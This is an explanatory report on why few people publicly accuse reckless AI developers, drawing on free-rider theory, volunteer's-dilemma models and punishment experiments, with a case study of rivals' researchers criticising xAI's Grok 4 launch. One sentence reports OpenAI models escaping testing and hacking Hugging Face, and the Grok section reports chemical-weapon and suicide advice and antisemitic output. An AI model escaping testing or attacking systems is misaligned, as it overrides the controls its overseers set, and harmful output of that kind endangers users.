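# Who pays for publicly challenging a reckless AI developer

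## What public confrontation is and who can do it

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known, and critics inside and outside the industry have accused one or another of these firms of taking serious risks with other people's safety. If such an accusation is true and the developer changes course, everyone exposed to the risk benefits, but the accuser alone bears the resulting loss of money, career prospects or access, or the legal trouble. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long studied situations in which one person bears the burden of helping many, mostly outside AI.

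### What counts as confrontation

Confrontation means publicly accusing a named developer of unsafe conduct, or formally acting against it, and losing something by doing so. The confronter may be a person, a firm, a group or a government. Examples include a lawsuit, a regulator's order and an employee's signed statement to a newspaper. The definition includes the loss because there would be no puzzle to explain if accusers lost nothing: people would make an accusation whenever they believed it.

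An engineer who tells a friend at another lab that the lab's safety tests look thin is giving private advice. The friend may act on it, but nobody else learns of the problem and the engineer risks little. General warnings about AI fall outside the definition too. *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, by the philosopher Juvshik, discusses the open letter of March 2023, in which thousands of researchers and technology leaders asked labs to pause the training of systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories used GPT-4 as a yardstick but accused no particular company.

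Ordinary commercial attacks are harder to distinguish from public confrontation. An advertisement that mocks a competitor's slow chatbot is plainly about quality, but a claim that the competitor endangers the public may also win customers. That claim still counts as confrontation if the firm making it names the competitor, alleges unsafe conduct and risks real harm to itself, such as a lawsuit or a lost partnership.

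People who disapprove of someone's conduct can usually respond in less risky ways than telling the offender. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch adults reported over two weeks the behaviour they found unacceptable and how they responded. They gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided the offender in 35%. Gossip carries less risk of retaliation, meaning harm that someone inflicts on a confronter in response, though it may be slower to stop the behaviour. In AI, the counterparts of gossip and avoidance are grumbling among researchers and quiet resignations.

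### What "reckless" means, and why people dispute it

A developer is reckless when it knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's safety that a careful developer would not take. The idea comes from criminal law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that Hawaii and other American states have followed, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" when doing so grossly deviates from what a law-abiding person would do in that situation. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but didn't is negligent instead.

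The difference between negligence and recklessness matters a good deal for AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, points out that a company may be over-confident about its own system and so spend too little on making it safe. That company would be negligent at worst. Anyone who alleges recklessness has to show what the developer knew, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own messages and test results.

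Reckless conduct is also not always illegal. The Code treats recklessness as a state of mind that counts towards guilt of a particular offence, so a prosecutor still has to find the offence. A firm can also break a reporting rule through a clerical slip without being reckless. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check what companies claim about them, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. A developer could therefore comply in full and still take a risk that its peers consider indefensible. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the incident in which OpenAI's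 models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That does not settle whether anyone at OpenAI behaved recklessly. By the time of that report, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about recklessness, because the risk has to be unjustifiable as well as large. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* repeats the Code drafters' example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless, because they reasonably believe the patient has no safer chance. AI developers could offer a similar defence. Askell and colleagues noted that a company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all if it expected a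 rival's even worse system to win otherwise. Whether that excuses the release depends on what the rival would have done, which safety tests can't establish.

People also often disagree about the facts. Askell and colleagues expected little consensus about whether a system was unsafe, since neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. Capabilities have changed enormously since 2019, but such disagreement persists. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, gave the French developer Mistral a failing grade. Mistral replied that the reviewers' approach penalised open models, which outsiders can scrutinise (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

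The "careful developer" standard is also hard to apply because frontier AI has only a handful of firms, whereas surgeons can be compared with a large profession that has a long record. The institute's reviewers accused four of these firms (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) of weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. If all the leading firms relax the same precaution, none of them deviates from common practice, and a critic has to argue that the common practice is itself reckless. The Code's drafters admitted that no formula settles the last step, in which a jury has to weigh everything and decide whether to condemn the conduct. A public confronter usually speaks long before any jury does, and so risks being wrong in addition to facing the other consequences of speaking out.

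### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes the two properties economists usually require: one person's enjoyment of the good leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude those who did not contribute. National defence is the textbook example, and order in a queue is a more familiar one.

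Everyone in a ticket line benefits from the rule that newcomers go to the back. Someone who cuts in benefits from the others' patience without waiting. This is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Suppose a customer objects and the intruder leaves. Everyone behind gets a place back, including those who stayed silent, but only the objector risked an ugly scene. The silent customers obeyed the rule themselves but left the burden of enforcing it to someone else, which is called second-order free riding.

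In the 1980s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his team tested how people respond to queue-jumpers by pushing into 129 queues at New York train stations, betting shops and other venues, according to *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008). *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (PsyBlog, 2008) reports that people reacted in only about half the cases, even counting dirty looks. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the breakdown by position. When a single intruder pushed in, the person directly behind objected 36% of the time and the next person 14%. The two people after that never objected, although the intruder delayed all four equally.

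When the person best placed to object to an intruder stayed silent, others rarely objected instead. In some trials Milgram put an accomplice directly behind the intruder's spot, who let the intruder in without protest. The next real customer objected 17% of the time, hardly more than before. With two silent accomplices in a row, nobody further back objected. Each arrangement covered only twenty-odd queues, so the percentages are rough. They would also fit if people regard an intrusion as the business of whoever stands just behind it.

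Besides free riding, fear of the offender's reaction can keep people quiet, even when there is no one else to rely on. For *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) had actors drop litter on railway platforms in Cologne near passengers standing alone, who could not leave the objection to someone else. Only about 15% of the 404 passengers said anything, and they were no likelier to object to a large bag of rubbish than to a coffee cup. In a parallel survey, among people who would mind the littering but keep silent, 54% gave fear of the litterer's reaction as the reason for the cup and 67% for the bag, so the worse offence looked more dangerous to challenge. Reducing this fear would not necessarily stop people from waiting for others to object.

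Punishment is itself a public good, as *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) argues, so people can benefit from it without contributing. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) explains that people who cooperate but never punish therefore end up better off than people who do both. Punishing the non-punishers would help, but that also burdens whoever does it, so people have the same reason to leave it to others. If everybody keeps silent, strictly speaking nobody is free riding, because there is no enforcement to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats this as a more severe form of the same problem, in which the good is never provided.

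### Free riding on safety and free riding on confrontation

Most writing on AI and free riding concerns a developer's own precautions. For Askell and colleagues, a company "defects" when it lets its investment in responsible development fall below an acceptable level. The company then moves faster, and competitors that fall behind have reason to cut their own precautions. Juvshik similarly argues that if some companies pause, others can carry on and benefit from everyone else's caution. This report calls both cases free riding on safety. Free riding on confrontation means leaving it to others to accuse a company of free riding on safety.

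A developer with exemplary precautions that never publicly criticizes a reckless competitor free-rides on confrontation but not on safety. A careless developer might do the opposite and denounce a rival for commercial reasons. Employees and campaign groups train no frontier models, so they have no precautions to cut, but they can still wait for someone else to speak.

Safety and confrontation also call for different contributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes public goods that people produce through restraint, such as limiting pollution, from those they produce by giving something up, such as volunteering for military service. Safety mostly requires restraint, while confrontation takes money, time and sometimes a career. A binding safety standard deals with free riding on safety only if somebody enforces it, which depends on somebody detecting and reporting breaches.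 Juvshik calls for enforcement and lists whistleblower protections among the tools, but doesn't explain why an insider or a competitor would come forward.

### The four groups

Rivals, employees, outsiders and governments can each confront a developer, and they start from very different positions. The table describes the typical case.

| Group | What it knows | What power it has | What it stands to lose | What it may gain privately |
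|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | How firms build and test such models and what precautions cost; little about the accused firm's internal decisions | Technical credibility, money, lawyers, a public platform | Partnerships, industry goodwill, shared reputation, scrutiny of its own conduct | Customers, recruits, tighter rules for a competitor |
| Employees | Internal test results, warnings and decisions | Disclosure, a formal report, resignation; little say over the outcome | Job, shares, future employment, legal costs | Standing among peers, sometimes a reward or a new post |
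| Outside researchers and campaign groups | Published documents and their own tests of released models | Publication, public grades, campaigns, some lawsuits | Access to models, funding, legal costs | Publicity, donations, academic credit |
| Governments | Whatever the law lets them demand, if their staff can interpret it | Investigations, fines, orders, new laws | Investment, political support, defeats in court | Votes, prestige, wider authority |

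Employees hold the best evidence of what a developer knew, which is needed to show recklessness, but they are also the easiest to punish. The law protects some of them as whistleblowers, people who report an organisation's wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, but late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Governments have the most power but often understand the systems least. Askell and colleagues warned that a regulator who cannot assess a system may be too strict or too lax. Companies can also move to another jurisdiction.

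In the Dutch diary study by Molho and colleagues, participants were more likely to confront an offender when they had more power, and more likely to gossip when they had less. Victims and bystanders felt much the same urge to punish, but victims confronted the offender far more often. If the same pattern holds here, employees would mostly talk among themselves, while a company that falls behind a corner-cutting competitor would have both a personal grievance and the means to air it. This is a guess, because companies with lawyers and shareholders are very different from individual Dutch adults. A rival might also stay quiet because of shared reputation, the part of a firm's standing that depends on how the public sees its whole industry. A scandal at one lab may drive away its accuser's customers too.

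The last column matters because private gain can solve a free-rider problem. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups get members to contribute by attaching private benefits to the contribution, such as cheap insurance for union members. Someone who expects to gain customers, donations or votes by confronting a developer needs less public spirit to do it. But the accused developer can point to that motive, which may persuade outsiders who cannot check the evidence.

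### Where the views divide

People who accept this picture still disagree about whether confrontation is too rare. Free-riding would lead to a shortage. But one accuser is sometimes enough for everybody (game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma), and private gain could also lead to too many accusations, some of them false. People also disagree about whether confrontation works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey of developers was "already having an impact in internal discussions". The survey supplements the public information behind the institute's grades. This is the accuser's own assessment, and it accompanied a set of grades that recorded weakening pledges.

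Even if everyone agrees to share the bill, it is hard to settle who should pay. Ozono and colleagues gave groups of four players tokens for a common project and further tokens that they could put into a punishment fund. When tokens were scarce and the fund was used to punish players who shirked the project, players stopped paying into it and cooperation stayed low. Cooperation rose only when the fund was used first to punish players who had not paid into it and then to punish those who shirked the project. Even then, the groups earned no more overall, because the losses from punishment offset the gains.

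The remaining disagreement is about institutions. Some proposals would protect or reward insiders who speak, or hold an accusation in confidence until a second witness makes a matching one. Others would make developers liable for one another's damage, or give a regulator the staff and evidence to act alone. Each would shift the burden of confrontation to other people, who have their own reasons to object.

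## Why a shared benefit leaves too few people willing to act

Suppose ten organisations face the same risk from a reckless developer, and any one of them could make it change course by accusing it in public. Each of the ten would then gain $3 million, and the accuser would lose $5 million. The group would gain $30 million in total at a cost of $5 million, but the accuser would end up $2 million worse off than if everyone had kept quiet, so nobody speaks. An organisation would lose by speaking even if it knew the other nine would stay silent, so its silence doesn't depend on hoping that somebody else will speak.

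Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, call this a missing hero dilemma. The ten organisations could escape it by paying an accuser 0.5 each, which would leave each of them 2.5 better off. But an organisation that keeps its 0.5 still gains 3 if the others pay. A pledge that binds only if all ten sign would remove that temptation, since any refusal would cancel the plan. That might work for ten firms that know one another, but it could not work for thousands of employees or the general public.

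Catastrophic risk from AI probably gives most individuals too little reason to act alone, even though their own lives are at stake. Suppose an employee's public accusation would lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses an illustrative value of $10 million for a life, meaning the rate at which people trade small risks of death for money. At that rate, the accusation is worth $10 to the employee, who could easily lose $100,000 by making it. It is worth $80 billion to eight billion people together, or $800 million if the average person would pay only a hundredth as much. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but the accusation would have to reduce the risk ten thousand times as much for the employee to break even.

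On the other hand, very little altruism would change the answer. An employee who gave each stranger's safety a ten-thousandth of the weight of their own would value the accusation at $8 million. Some people do act at a loss, as Diekmann and Przepiorka found when they put 216 students into groups of four, in which one member could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any victim could restore everybody's money by paying 55, for a net loss of 5 units, or about five Swiss centimes. A purely selfish victim would never do this, but at least one victim did after 44% of thefts. Because the loss was so small, this is weak evidence about people who could lose a career.

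### When one accuser is enough

If an accuser loses less by speaking out than they personally gain, and one accuser is still enough for everybody, the situation is a volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann (1985) presented this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of social traps, such as when bystanders at an emergency all leave it to one another to help.

Each of N actors gains b if anyone speaks, and each speaker loses c, where c is less than b. An actor should speak if they expect everyone else to stay silent, and otherwise keep quiet. So there are N stable outcomes with exactly one speaker, but actors who cannot communicate beforehand have no way to agree on who it will be. If they are all in the same position and reason alike, the natural solution is for each to speak with the same probability.

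An actor who speaks gets b − c for certain. An actor who keeps quiet gets b unless all the others keep quiet too. If each actor stays silent with probability q, keeping quiet is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. People randomise only when both options are equally good, so q^(N−1) = c/b, which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Actors | Each actor's chance of speaking, c/b = 0.5 | Nobody speaks, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody speaks, c/b = 0.5 | Nobody speaks, c/b = 0.9 |
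|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 16% | 6% | 42% | 88% |
| 10 | 7% | 8% | 46% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

As the group grows, each actor's willingness to accuse falls faster than the number of actors rises, so larger groups are more likely to have no accuser. Olson had made a similar claim about large groups in general. But the chance that nobody speaks never exceeds c/b, and the table shows that c, what an accuser loses by speaking, matters far more than the number of actors. In this model, a reform that lowered c would do more good than one that narrowed down who was responsible for accusing. Free riders gain no advantage on average, because every actor's expected payoff is b − c, the same as they would get by speaking.

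Experiments mostly support the claim that each person is less likely to act in a larger group, but mostly contradict the claim that a larger group is less likely to have anyone act. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, ran a similar theft game with 252 students, in which recovering the money cost a victim half of what that victim had lost. Each victim acted 47% of the time when there were two victims and 24% when there were five. The 24% was well above the predicted 16%, and high enough that the additional victims made up for each one's lower rate, so the thief was no more likely to get away with it in the larger group.

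Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. She had 648 people each decide once whether to volunteer, at a cost of €5 or €8, for a benefit of €10 to each group member. In groups of about 100, roughly a fifth volunteered, where the theory predicts under 1%. All sixteen groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer. Groups of three did worst, with no volunteer in 33% of them when volunteering cost €5 and in 59% when it cost €8. She also reviews Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, who found that people volunteered less in larger groups, but that those groups were more likely to get at least one volunteer. Campos-Mercade, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, reports the same for people in need, who received help sooner and more often when there were more bystanders.

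Part of the explanation may be that some people want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group, then let those who received it volunteer to compensate the one who didn't. Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered as soon as they could, even though they could have waited to see whether someone else would. If 15% of people are like this, a random group of ten will include at least one of them 80% of the time, and a group of a hundred almost always will.

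That is a serious objection to using the simple volunteer's dilemma to explain why nobody comes forward, but its force depends on how much a volunteer stands to lose. In the sessions where Bergstrom and colleagues announced the donors' names at the end, raising the cost from $1 to $4 cut the share of eager volunteers from 36% to 19%, and the share who would not help even as the only possible donor rose from 17% to 42%. Nobody has measured the share of eager volunteers when volunteering could end a career. If it were one in a thousand, a company with a thousand informed insiders would still have no eager accuser 37% of the time, and a company with ten would almost certainly have none.

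### Unequal costs

Potential accusers of an AI developer are in different positions, which leads to a strange mathematical result. Diekmann (1993) illustrates it with a price cartel in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*. If one member undercuts the agreed price, the firm that could discipline it most cheaply is the least likely to do so.

In one game, two players each gain 100 if either acts, but acting reduces the strong player's payoff by 20 and the weak player's by 80. For both to be indifferent between acting and waiting, the strong player must stay passive 80% of the time and the weak player 20%. In this solution, the strong player usually waits and the weak one usually acts. The opposite happened in Diekmann's experiment with these payoffs, where 16% of strong players stayed passive, compared with 93% of weak ones. They behaved as if it were obvious that the strong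 player should act, which is the game's other stable solution.

Giving one player a lower cost helps less when the difference is small and the group is larger. When one player had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, the strong player stayed passive 70% of the time. Strong players act more often with practice. Przepiorka and Diekmann had people play 15 rounds with costs of 25 and 35, and in the last five rounds the strong player among five victims acted 84% of the time. In Diekmann and Przepiorka's groups of four, giving one victim a slightly lower cost raised the share of thefts that somebody punished from 73% to 81%, and from 44% to 60% when punishing meant a loss for everyone. When a caught thief also paid a penalty, theft was rarest where victims gained from punishing and one of them could do it at a lower cost than the others.

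If this carries over to AI, inequality among the people who could confront a developer helps, provided they agree on who is strongest. The students could see who was strongest on a screen. In AI, an employee may have the evidence, a rival the money and lawyers, and a regulator the legal powers, so each can sincerely believe that one of the others is the obvious person to act. They also don't get 15 rounds of practice with the same game, as the students did.

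### When one accuser is not enough

Suppose a newspaper or regulator takes a charge seriously only if at least two people make it, so a lone accuser suffers a personal loss and achieves nothing. Universal silence is now stable, which it wasn't before, because speaking is pointless if nobody else will. Randomising also helps much less. An actor's accusation makes a difference only if exactly one other person speaks. If five actors all speak with the same probability, the chance of that is at most about 42%. If the loss from speaking is half the benefit, speaking is worthwhile only when that chance is at least 50%, so the only stable outcome in which all five behave alike is silence. Two people who trust each other and agree beforehand would both gain by speaking, which makes private conversation among potential accusers far more valuable than when one accuser is enough.

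Acting together may also protect accusers. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) return to the case where one volunteer is enough, but assume that each volunteer's loss falls sharply as more join. They give whistleblowing as an example, since it is impractical to retaliate against many people at once. With a benefit of 1, someone who acts alone loses c, each of two loses c², and each of three loses c³. For c = 0.5, their equations put the chance that nobody speaks at 11% in a group of two, 20% in a group of five and 23% in a group of ten, about half the figures in the standard model. When the loss from acting alone is low enough, 0.1 for example, larger groups are less likely than smaller ones to stay silent.

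How quickly retaliation falls as more people speak out would have to be measured, and the formula's assumption is optimistic. A company can dismiss five critics nearly as easily as one if it doesn't need any of them. The model also assumes that everyone chooses at the same moment. In practice, somebody speaks first and faces retaliation alone until others follow, if they do.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied what happens when people can watch one another. He imagined a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot unprompted, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who will join only once 99 are. The whole crowd riots. If the second person's threshold is two instead of one, the first person riots alone, because nobody else will join a lone rioter. The two crowds hold almost identical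 opinions, but someone who saw only the outcomes would think one was full of radicals and the other had a single troublemaker.

The economist Timur Kuran explained why outsiders can't look up the thresholds. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he described preference falsification, in which people misstate their views because of social pressure. If most staff at a lab privately think its conduct is reckless but praise it in meetings, each of them underestimates how many colleagues would side with them. Kuran applied the idea to the 1989 collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, which surprised even the dissidents. Employees who speak only after a first colleague resigns would fit this account, as would groups that agree with a charge but don't sign it, though in either case those who come forward late may just have learned something new.

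The theory is hard to use as evidence for a shortage of accusers because thresholds are hidden, so one can explain any silence by high thresholds and any outburst by a small change in them. People can also falsify their views in the other direction. Once criticism becomes fashionable, people who privately think a developer careful may join in, so a long list of accusers is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory does imply that silence inside a company is poor evidence that its staff are content.

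### Experiments on costly punishment

The theories so far mostly assume that people weigh their own gains and losses. Many experiments have tested whether people do this when they can pay to punish someone who exploits the group.

In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), Toshio Yamagishi had 48 groups of four people decide how much to give to the others, and then how much to pay into a shared fund that fined whoever had given least. People contributed to the fund, and groups with a strong enough fine cooperated more. Those who generally distrusted others gave less to them but more to the fund. This fits his theory that people support enforcement when they have given up on voluntary cooperation.

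In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether individuals would spend their own money to punish others. They put 240 students in groups of four and gave each player 20 units per round. Each unit contributed to a common project returned 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor lost money while the group gained. After seeing the contributions, players could spend one unit to take three from another member. The experimenters reshuffled the groups so that no two people met twice, and a punisher therefore could not benefit if the target behaved better later. Even so, 84% of players punished at least once over six rounds, and 34% did so more than five times. Most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. Contributions rose when players could punish and declined when they couldn't. Drawing on several such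 experiments, *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that people also punish when others cannot immediately observe it, so a wish to look good doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

Fehr and Gächter's experiment did not allow retaliation, so it does not rule out a shortage of confronters. Nikos Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008) added a stage in which punished players could strike back at whoever had punished them. They retaliated after about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than those with no means of punishment.

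This experiment is the most relevant to public confrontation because an AI developer can always retaliate by dismissing, suing or cutting off its accuser. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, since its players had similar resources to strike back with, and a developer usually has far more than the employee or researcher who criticises it. However, a court or a newspaper can restrain a developer, while the students in the experiment had nobody to appeal to.

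### Individual and pooled punishment

A shared fund like Yamagishi's has an advantage over individual punishment because the offender has no single person to retaliate against. It also limits the regress in which somebody has to punish the non-punishers. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) explains that a group that collects the money in advance can identify non-payers before anyone has committed an offence. The drawback is that members pay even in years without an offence.

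Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, used simulations to work out when such a fund survives. Players on a grid follow one of three strategies. Punishers pay into the common project and the punishment fund, cooperators pay into the project only, and defectors pay into neither. The fund fines defectors the full amount and can fine cooperators a fraction of that amount. Strategies with higher earnings spread.

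Punishers and cooperators contribute equally to the project, but punishers also contribute to the fund, and cooperators pay a fine for not doing so. The fund survives only if that fine is larger than the contribution to it. Perc set the contribution at 1 and fined cooperators half as much as defectors, so the tipping point was a fine of 2 for defectors. Cooperators completely displaced the punishers when that fine was 1.99, and the punishers wiped out the cooperators when it was 2.01. Outright defectors were less of a threat. Under favourable conditions, they could make up half of the population while the fund still covered its costs, provided no cooperators remained.

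Experiments with people are consistent with this. In Ozono and colleagues' study, groups cooperated more when the fund punished non-payers first, and *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues in which most people chose a shared fund if it also punished those who didn't contribute to it. For AI developers, the difficult part is imposing the fine that Perc takes for granted. In his model, well-behaved firms are fined if they refuse to support enforcement, and somebody already has the authority to collect. A government can collect the fine through taxes or a compulsory levy. A voluntary association of labs can at most expel a member that won't pay, which deters only labs that value membership.

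### Whether laboratory punishment happens elsewhere

The philosopher Francesco Guala raised the best-known objection to this literature in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). He accepted that people pay to punish others in laboratories but denied that this explains how real groups keep order. Experimenters let their subjects punish but usually give them no cheaper way to respond. Studies of small societies without police describe gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which are only a small burden on each participant. When such a group takes drastic action against an offender, its members have generally agreed on it first, so no individual has to face the offender alone.

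Later field studies partly answer Guala. Some of the railway passengers in Cologne and some of the Dutch diarists confronted offenders, so people do punish strangers and acquaintances at some risk to themselves, though much less readily than Fehr and Gächter's students did. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011) that the Turkana, herders in East Africa, beat or fine men who desert or show cowardice on cattle raids, without a central authority to order it. But the warriors' peers decide on the punishment together, which is closer to what Guala describes than to the experiments. Defenders of the experiments add that a credible threat makes actual punishment rare, so seeing little punishment doesn't prove that there is no threat.

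Guala's argument supports the claim that few people will confront a wrongdoer alone. But it undermines the inference that bad conduct therefore goes unchecked, since groups have often controlled it through joint action and disapproval that takes little effort or risk. It is doubtful that these methods work on a large company, because a firm can withstand ridicule that a member of a small band would find unbearable. The record of other industries is a better guide to that question than laboratory experiments or studies of herders.

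### How well the models fit AI developers

The theft games resemble accusing an AI developer of recklessness in that the benefit is shared, at least for catastrophic risks, and a lone accuser is exposed to retaliation. But in the games everybody knows that the thief stole and that one payment will return the money. Potential accusers of an AI developer can't be sure that they are right or that the charge will change anything, and both doubts reduce the expected benefit. If success is worth 10 to the accuser and speaking out brings a loss of 5, speaking out is worthwhile when success is certain. With a 40% chance of success, the expected benefit is 4, which is less than the loss, and the volunteer's dilemma becomes a missing hero dilemma. Some of the resulting silence is welcome, because some of the accusations would have been false.

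The basic models also have everyone decide once, at the same moment, whereas real critics can wait to see whether someone else acts. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three students two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all three. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in around two-thirds of those it happened only in the last moments. The students could see the clock, but nobody knows the deadline for challenging a developer whose next system may be dangerous, so critics who wait until the end could speak up only after the harm has happened.

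A developer that confronts a rival may slow itself down in the race between them, which the standard games ignore. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can take precautions or skip them to move faster. A firm that punishes an unsafe competitor slows both the competitor and itself, so a safe firm that leaves the punishing to others moves faster than those that do it. Punishment does harm in the model if skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is below about 33%, because society then does better when firms take the risk. That threshold shouldn't reassure anyone about catastrophic AI, because a disaster in the model wipes out only the careless firm's own gains. Counting harm to the public would lower the threshold, perhaps to almost nothing.

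The weakest assumption may be that one successful confrontation benefits everybody. In Polborn's model, firms choose how few restrictions to place on a dangerous technology. Fewer restrictions improve a firm's chance of winning the race, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted firm. A firm that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all the firms are equally lax. If a confronter then forces one firm to add restrictions, the overall risk doesn't fall unless all the others do the same, and in a race of three or more, no remaining firm can lower it alone. A confronter would have to move several developers at once, which would demand more of the confronter and leave more companies able to retaliate.

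## The view that rival developers should speak up

In Diekmann's experiments, people mostly left the job to the player who had the least to lose by doing it. Among those who could accuse an AI developer, that player is often a rival. An employee may lose a livelihood by speaking, whereas a competing lab can afford a lawsuit. The lab's researchers also run similar safety tests on similar models, so they can recognise a missing or careless test that a journalist would overlook.

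A rival's leaders also have an audience, and can draw public replies that few academics or campaigners could. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI progress. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI all replied publicly that day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

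Shared reputation also gives rivals a selfish reason to speak up, because one firm's accident could turn customers and legislators against all of them. Mancur Olson argued that a group member with a large enough stake in a public good may provide it even if nobody else contributes. Frontier AI has a handful of very large firms, so if Olson is right, at least one of them should find it worthwhile to confront a reckless competitor.

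### Grok 4 and the missing system card

The best-documented case of rivals' staff criticising a developer concerns xAI, Musk's AI company. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. The same week, xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, without a system card, the safety-test report that leading developers normally publish at launch. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had not joined the White House commitments of July 2023, in which several developers promised such reports. But it had signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments.

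Grok 4, the new model, soon had problems too. Users who asked for its surname could get "MechaHitler", because it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company said it had adjusted the model's instructions and published the details.

Two safety researchers at competing labs objected on X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called the situation "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had published no system card, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major labs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4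 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

Barak and Marks seem to have spoken for themselves rather than for their employers. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* attributed the alarm to the two companies but quoted only the researchers' posts. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, and insisted that "it's not about competition". This arrangement suits an employer because a competitor suffers if the charge holds up, and the company can describe it as one employee's opinion if it turns out to be wrong. But a researcher's post commits the employer to nothing, so the accused firm has less reason to fear what the employer will do next.

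About five weeks later, on 20 August, xAI published a risk management framework and its first model card (another name for a system card). The criticism may have prompted this, but xAI had issued a draft framework six months earlier and promised an update within three months, so the update was already overdue when it released Grok 4. Journalists and anonymous testers had also criticised xAI, so it is impossible to say how much Barak and Marks contributed.

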